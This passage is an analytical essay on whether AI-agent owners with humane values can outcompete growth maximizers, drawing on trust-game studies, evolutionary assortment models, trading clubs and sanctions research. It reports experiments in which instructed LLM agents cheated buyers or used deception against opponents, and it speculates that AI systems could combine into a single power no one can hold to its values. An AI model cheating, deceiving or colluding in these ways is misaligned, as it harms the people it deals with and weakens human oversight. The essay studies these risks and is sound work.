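Suppose an agent's reputation is worth 40, switching to a new identity costs 1, and there is no deposit. If the new identity is worth 5, the agent will stay honest unless it can steal more than 36. If it can rebuild its reputation so quickly that the new identity is worth 30, it will steal anything above 11. A benign owner doesn't want to steal, but its customers can't tell it from an owner who is waiting for the chance. The benign owner could help them by tying its agents to a legal identity that it can't easily abandon, though a growth maximizer could do the same and steal only when the gain was worth losing that identity too.

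### What happens when owners change the instructions?

AI models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up human attitudes toward trust. Researchers have tested this with the trust game, described in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024). One player receives $10 and can send some of it to a stranger, who receives three times the amount sent and decides how much to return. A player who expects the stranger to be selfish should send nothing, but people usually send about half.

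*Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) reports a "collapse" of trust in newer GPT models playing this game. If that pattern is general, later training may remove the trust that AI systems learn from human writing. But the game doesn't measure how agents respond to signs of trustworthiness, because the other player is anonymous. Sending money may also reflect generosity. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025), which uses 36 versions of such games, notes that people sometimes send money even when the other player can't return any.

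A short instruction can change what agents are willing to pay for. When Allouah and colleagues told models to prioritize price, the models became much more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the "Overall Pick" badge. An owner who wants to maximize returns could therefore use such an instruction to reduce part of the trust premium. Agents' preferences can also change without a new instruction. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row.

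Erlei and Meub gave some experts no particular goal and told others to care only about their own earnings, to dislike inequality, or to value everyone's total gain. Experts with no goal behaved like the selfish ones and cheated buyers when they could. The other two groups rarely cheated, although experts told to dislike inequality more often gave buyers expensive treatments they didn't need.

Experts instructed to value everyone's total gain attracted buyers by charging ruinously low prices, and most of the benefit went to the buyers rather than the experts. The experiment doesn't show how much these experts would have earned competing against selfish ones, because all the experts in a market had the same instructions. Letting buyers recognize experts they had dealt with before had only small and inconsistent effects on cheating.

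Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment was closer to a contest between benign owners and maximizers. They had agents running on Kimi K2, a Chinese model, write programs to play two games. They told some agents only to maximize their score, others to maximize it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception whenever it helped. Before writing each new program, every agent could read the one its opponent had used in the previous round.

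Agents of all three kinds generally scored highest against the scrupulous ones, which lost a moderate amount to the others. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the more successful kinds became more common. In a coin-collecting game, the agents that only maximized their score took over completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the scrupulous or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on how common each was at the start.

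So scruples were sometimes sustainable, but being a good partner didn't guarantee success. The researchers decided who played whom, so an agent that preferred scrupulous partners couldn't seek them out or offer them better terms. As a result, the scrupulous agents couldn't demand anything in return for the value they gave their opponents.

### How to measure a premium for benevolence

None of these experiments measures what an AI agent would pay for an owner's benevolence, as opposed to its reliability, or tests AI buyers with an ethical label such as Fair Trade. The closest evidence comes from human buyers. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes experiments in which human experts could delegate their decisions to an AI system and, in some versions, choose the system's goal. Erlei and Meub report that when buyers could see that goal, experts who cared about others could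 outcompete selfish experts by delegating.

That result is encouraging for benign owners, because the experts earned an advantage by showing that they cared about the people paying them. But it doesn't show whether buyers would also reward care for outsiders, or whether an AI buyer would respond the same way.

A better experiment could tell buyers the sellers' goals and use the pricing method of Buecheler and colleagues. AI buyers would choose between two sellers with the same product, contract and record of keeping promises. One seller's AI system would have instructions to avoid harming others even when the contract allowed harm, and the other's to maximize profit. An independent auditor would tell buyers which was which. The researchers would then raise the benign seller's price until the buyers chose it only half the time.

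Suppose there is a 10% chance that the seller can profit from something the contract doesn't cover, and that doing so would cost the buyer 50. The table shows the most that a buyer who wants only to maximize its owner's returns should pay for the benign seller.

| Whom the seller cares about | How the buyer knows | What the contract covers | Most the buyer should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer | An auditor confirms it | Leaves the gap | 5 |
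| The buyer | An auditor confirms it | Covers everything | 0 |
| The buyer | The seller says so, as every seller does | Leaves the gap | 0 |
| Only outsiders | An auditor confirms it | Leaves the gap | 0 |

The researchers should run each version twice, once with buyers that have no particular goal and once with buyers instructed to maximize returns. If only the buyers without a goal paid extra for a seller that cared about outsiders, the premium would probably come from attitudes the model had learned from human writing. An owner who didn't share those attitudes would lose money on every purchase, and could stop the loss by changing the agent's instructions.

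## Can benign owners gain by dealing mainly with each other?

The scrupulous agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment could not choose their partners, but real owners usually can. If benign owners deal mainly with each other, most of the benefit of their honesty and restraint goes to other benign owners instead of to maximizers. They may also be able to shut maximizers out of profitable deals. This is the most hopeful argument that human-centered values can survive competition. But the strategy works only if benign owners can recognize each other, and it works much better if they already control most of the economy.

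### Why competition might favor cooperation

Some writers fear that competition among huge numbers of AI systems would eliminate every value except growth. Beren Millidge answered in his December 2025 talk that human values also came out of fierce competition. People who work together can beat the same number of people working alone, so evolution favored affection and friendship, which help people cooperate, and anger, which makes them punish cheats. Millidge thinks AI systems that face similar conditions might develop similar values.

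Millidge also thinks a competitor's success gives others a reason to work against it. Plankton all compete for the same sunlight, but no species has taken over the ocean. When one becomes very common, others gain by specializing in countering it. He compares this to people banding together against someone who is seizing power. If most AI systems had overlapping values, he argues, they would have a strong incentive to combine against one whose goal was to turn everything into paperclips, even if they disagreed about much else.

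Millidge lists several conditions for cooperative values to evolve, and doubts that advanced AI will meet all of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A group can stop any one member | One system may become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Partners are worth more than victims | Systems that each want only one thing may have little to trade |
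| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AI systems may remember better than people do |
| Some risk of deception | Much of morality exists to prevent cheating | Perfect monitoring could make those values unnecessary |
| Limited computing power | Agents follow simple rules, such as not stealing | A powerful system could calculate exactly when to cheat |

Perfect monitoring would preserve cooperation but make good character less important. Cooperation could also last among systems that constantly calculated whether to cheat, if they never found a good enough opportunity.

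*In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (Alexander 2014) makes a similar argument about people. Alexander was replying to an acquaintance who thought that anyone serious about winning a political fight should be willing to lie. He argues that people who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return gradually form a successful community, and that outsiders then either accept its rules or lose out to it. Catholics and Protestants, for example, both gained when they agreed to stop killing each other, and again when they stopped using the government to suppress each other's worship.

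Alexander worries less about people who openly reject the community's rules, whom members can easily avoid, than about people who claim to follow the rules and then break them. He also worries about exceptions. If one group reserves the right to lie for a good cause, another will demand the same right, and a third will decide the agreement is no longer worth keeping.

His historical evidence is selective. He mentions the early Christians, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who all succeeded without violence, but he concedes that Jews who resisted the Nazis peacefully did not do well. He says a community like this needs a certain level of civilization around it before it can grow.

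Later events have weakened another of his examples, Aung San Suu Kyi, whom he praised for her peaceful opposition to Myanmar's military rulers. From 2016 she shared power with the generals, and in 2019 she defended Myanmar at the International Court of Justice against the charge that its army had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Her cooperation with the generals did not help the Rohingya, and it did not stop the army from overthrowing and imprisoning her in 2021.

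Alexander's community also admits anyone who keeps its rules, including a growth maximizer with no wish to help people the rules don't mention.

### How often helpers need to meet

Biologists and economists have worked out how much partner choice helpers need to keep up with non-helpers. Suppose an owner gives up 1 unit to help a partner, who gains 3. If owners meet at random, helpers and non-helpers receive the same amount of help on average, but helpers fall behind because they give up 1 unit each time they help.

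*Assortment*, r, measures how far meetings depart from chance. It is the probability that a helper's partner is also a helper, minus the probability that a non-helper's partner is a helper. Helpers receive 3r more help than non-helpers and lose 1 by giving it, so their net advantage is 3r − 1, which is positive only if r is above one third. The next table shows the results when helpers are 20% of all owners.

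| Assortment | Helpers who meet a helper | Non-helpers who meet a helper | Helper's average gain | Non-helper's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1/3 | 47% | 13% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1/2 | 60% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 2 | 0 |

In this example, helpers come out ahead once they do more than 47% of their business with each other, so they don't have to avoid non-helpers completely. In general, helpers gain when assortment exceeds the cost of helping divided by its benefit. William Hamilton used a similar rule in the 1960s to explain why animals help their relatives, who probably carry the same genes for helping.

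Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked what values would evolve if nobody could see anyone else's values but similar people still tended to meet, for example because they grew up in the same place. They found that evolution favors a mixture of two aims. One is to get the most for yourself, given what your partner does. The other is to do whatever would give you the most if your partner did the same thing. If κ is the weight on the second aim, a person who does x while a partner does y values the result at

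(1 − κ) × (payoff from doing x when the partner does y) + κ × (payoff from doing x when the partner also does x).

The value of κ that survives equals the degree of assortment. Suppose a few newcomers behave differently from everyone else. If assortment is one half, a newcomer meets another newcomer about half the time, so the newcomers' success depends equally on how their behavior does against the majority and how it does against itself. A population with κ of one half already gives these two considerations equal weight and has chosen the best behavior by that standard, so no newcomer can do better.

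In the helping example, not helping changes nothing, so it is worth 0. Helping is worth −1 by the selfish aim and 3 − 1 = 2 by the moral one. A person with these values helps if −(1 − κ) + 2κ is positive, which again requires κ > 1/3.

The change can also be gradual, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma where two honest owners got 3 each. According to Alger and Weibull's formula, people whose values match the degree of assortment always cheat when assortment is below a quarter and are always honest when it is above two thirds. At one half, they are honest 67% of the time.

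Alger and Weibull also show that selfishness survives when assortment is zero, meaning that partners meet at random, as Dekel and colleagues had found. So benign owners who deal with whoever comes along can't expect to survive just because they are good partners.

### Choosing partners with the same values

In Alger and Weibull's model, assortment is a fixed feature of society. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2023) let people create it by switching partners. An arrangement lasts only if no two people would both prefer each other to their current partners.

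Simple kindness does badly in this model. Suppose an owner cares about its partner's income as much as its own. It will prefer a deal that gives it 1 and its partner 9 to one that gives each of them 4, because the total is 10 instead of 8. A selfish partner can therefore take nearly everything.

Wang and Wu find that when people can see each other's values, selfish people do at least as well as any rival if they insist on deals that produce the largest possible total and then try to get as much of it as they can. Any of them who receives less than half can find someone with the same values and split the largest total equally. Since no pair can produce more than that total, no other group can average more than half of it.

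This strategy may fail when values are hidden, because someone who leaves a bad partner might end up with a worse one who only pretended to share their values. Wang and Wu find that a more clannish type still succeeds. Its members care only about dealings with their own kind, and in those dealings they try to produce the largest total payoff. By their own standards, they lose nothing if they leave one outsider and accidentally join another, so they keep looking until they find each other.

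These people care only about their own group, like the successful newcomers in Dekel and colleagues' model, so the result is more encouraging for cooperation than for human-centered values. The model also assumes that changing partners is easy.

### Can benign owners recognize each other?

Partner choice doesn't help benign owners if they keep choosing the wrong partners. Suppose half of all owners are helpers, and a test identifies each owner correctly with the same probability, a. Owners who pass deal only with each other, and so do owners who fail. Assortment is then (2a − 1)².

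| Accuracy of the test | Assortment | Helpers' lead per deal |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | −0.88 |
| 70% | 0.16 | −0.52 |
| 79% | 0.34 | about 0 |
| 88% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 1.43 |

Helpers who relied on a test that correctly predicted whether others would cooperate 70% of the time would still fall behind. They would be comfortably ahead if the test were right 88% of the time, which is how accurately o4-mini predicted whether short programs would cooperate. However, owners with money at stake would try to fool the test.

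The test must also cover how owners treat outsiders, because a maximizer that always helps its partners would not need to deceive anyone to pass a test of how it treats partners.

### What it costs to shut someone out

Christiano pointed out that preferential dealing favors the larger group. If a minority trades mainly with people who share its values, the majority can do the same with more partners to choose from, an advantage the minority can't match. The majority can also stop the minority, for example by outlawing what it does.

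A simple calculation shows how much the size of a trading club matters. Suppose trade adds 4 points a year to the growth of an owner who can deal with the whole economy, and proportionally less for an owner who can deal with only part of it. Benign owners form a club and trade only with each other, so the maximizers can trade only among themselves. Each club member also grows 1 point a year more slowly because of its values.

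| Club's share of the economy | Members' growth from trade | Maximizers' growth from trade | Members' lead after values cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 2.8 | −2.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 62.5% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

With 30% of the economy, the club mainly isolates itself. It needs nearly two thirds of the economy just to offset a values cost of one point. A smaller club could still succeed if it controlled something the maximizers couldn't replace, such as the factories that make the most advanced chips.

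Even the successful clubs grow more slowly than they would if everyone traded with everyone. At 70%, each member gives up 1.2 points a year to hold the maximizers back, so each has a reason to trade with them secretly. A member who was caught and expelled could trade only with the maximizers, and its gain from trade would fall from 2.8 points to 1.2. If these gains are yearly income and interest is 5%, secret trade pays only if the chance of discovery is below about 4% a year. If interest were 50% in a fast AI economy, secret trade would pay if that chance were below about 38%.

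### What economic sanctions achieve

States have often tried to change a government's behavior by refusing to trade with it. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott studied 115 cases since the First World War and judged 40 of them, about a third, successful. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target had met the demands, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions had contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success.

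Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, accepted only 5 of the 40 successes. Of the other 35, he argued that military force had settled 18, that there was no evidence the target had given in for 8, that 6 were not really economic sanctions, and that 3 were unclear. By his count, sanctions worked less than 5% of the time.

Much of the disagreement is about what sanctions should get credit for. Pape counted sanctions as a success only if nothing else, such as an invasion, explained the outcome more convincingly. Elliott (1998), in *The Sanctions Glass*, replied that governments usually combine sanctions with other kinds of pressure, so it makes little sense to ask what sanctions achieve alone. An alliance of benign owners would probably combine methods too, lobbying for laws and bringing lawsuits while refusing to trade.

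Both counts may also miss the most successful cases. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that a target which expects to give in has good reason to do so as soon as it hears the threat. No sanctions follow, so the case never enters a list of sanctions. Similarly, a club could have its greatest effect on maximizers that behaved well to avoid exclusion. Those maximizers would bear the imitation cost and treat people better, without the club excluding anyone.

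Earlier studies had found that sanctions often worked worse when more countries took part. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), Drezner traced this to problems with enforcement. Countries in an informal coalition tend to resume trading with the target, while the support of an international organization helps to prevent this. A club of benign owners likewise couldn't rely on general goodwill and would need someone to inspect its members and punish those who cheated.

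A maximizer excluded from a club can also replace the lost trade by dealing with outsiders. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, India bought about 2% of its imported oil from Russia. After Western countries cut their purchases, Russia offered discounts, and by 2023 it supplied more than a third of India's imported oil. An excluded maximizer could offer similar discounts to any owner who cared more about price than about the club's rules.

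The evidence on sanctions may understate what exclusion could do for benign owners. Sanctions usually aim to change a government's policy, whereas benign owners gain relative to a maximizer if exclusion just slows its growth more than their own. But the slowdown has to last as long as the competition does, and the benign owners may tire of the losses they take to maintain it.

### An owner that needs no partners

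Millidge distinguishes between an owner that is more powerful than any other and one that is more powerful than all the others combined. The others can stop the first kind of owner by working together, but not the second, and their willingness to trade with the second may not matter either.

Benign owners may have little time to act. Suppose a maximizer controls 46% of all resources and nine other owners control 6% each, so that together the nine have enough to outmatch it. If the maximizer's resources grow five percentage points a year faster than theirs, it will overtake all nine combined in about three years. If AI made every growth rate ten times higher, it would overtake them in about four months.

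Each of the nine would also prefer to let the others stop the maximizer. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's post, notes that smaller groups have less incentive to pay for things that benefit everyone, but benefit from them just as much. Suppose each owner would lose 5 if the maximizer took over, and stopping it would cost 18. If the nine split the cost evenly, each would pay 2 to save 5. But an owner that expects the other eight to manage without it can keep its 2, and no owner would pay 18 alone to save 5.

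Millidge also considers whether a coalition could itself become the dominant power. If joining is better than staying out, AI systems might keep joining until only one combined system is left. He hopes it would have to offer values nearly everyone could accept, because otherwise the others wouldn't join. But once every system had joined, no rival could hold it to those values.

### People who can't join

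Millidge suggests that people could experiment with giving AI systems many different values, as long as the values all the systems share are reasonably good for humans. But the systems might share very few values. One owner may care about its own country, another about its customers and a third about members of its religion. All three would support a rule against stealing from each other, but perhaps none would support a rule to feed people outside all three groups.

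When owners do care about the same people, they can help those people more effectively by acting together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes how people who mostly want different things can all gain by jointly paying for something they all value a little. Suppose each of ten owners values a dollar spent on its own projects five times as much as a dollar spent on poor people. Acting alone, each would spend nothing on the poor. But if all ten agree to give a dollar, the poor get ten dollars, which each owner values as much as two dollars spent on its own projects.

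By their own standards, all ten owners have doubled the value of their money. But if they would otherwise have invested that money, they now grow more slowly than a maximizer that stayed out of the agreement. Joint giving slows its members' growth less only when the amount people need is fixed, because ten owners can then split a bill that one would otherwise have paid alone.

Caring about outsiders also makes it harder for benign owners to survive by choosing each other as partners. In the helping example, suppose each benign owner spends another 0.5 per deal on people outside the club. Its lead over non-helpers falls to 3r − 1.5, so assortment (r) must exceed one half. A maximizer that helped other members but spent nothing on outsiders would earn 0.5 more per deal than the benign owners. If the club let it stay, it would outgrow them however much they favored each other.

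Millidge worries that people may be left out as AI systems deal with each other much faster than people can talk. He suggests connecting human brains directly to computers so that people could take part. If that worked, it might give people something to offer, but the technology is speculative and wouldn't help anyone who couldn't get it or didn't want it.

A simpler solution is to make spending on outsiders a condition of membership, with independent auditors to check it. A maximizer could join if it spent the same 1 point a year as everyone else. In the trade example, it would want to join any club with more than 62.5% of the economy, because it would lose more by staying out than by meeting the requirement. Below that share, members who cared only about growth would want to leave. A large enough club could therefore make even maximizers support people who had nothing to trade. But these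 maximizers would want the club to drop the requirement, and if they had a vote, the benign members would need to outnumber them to keep it.
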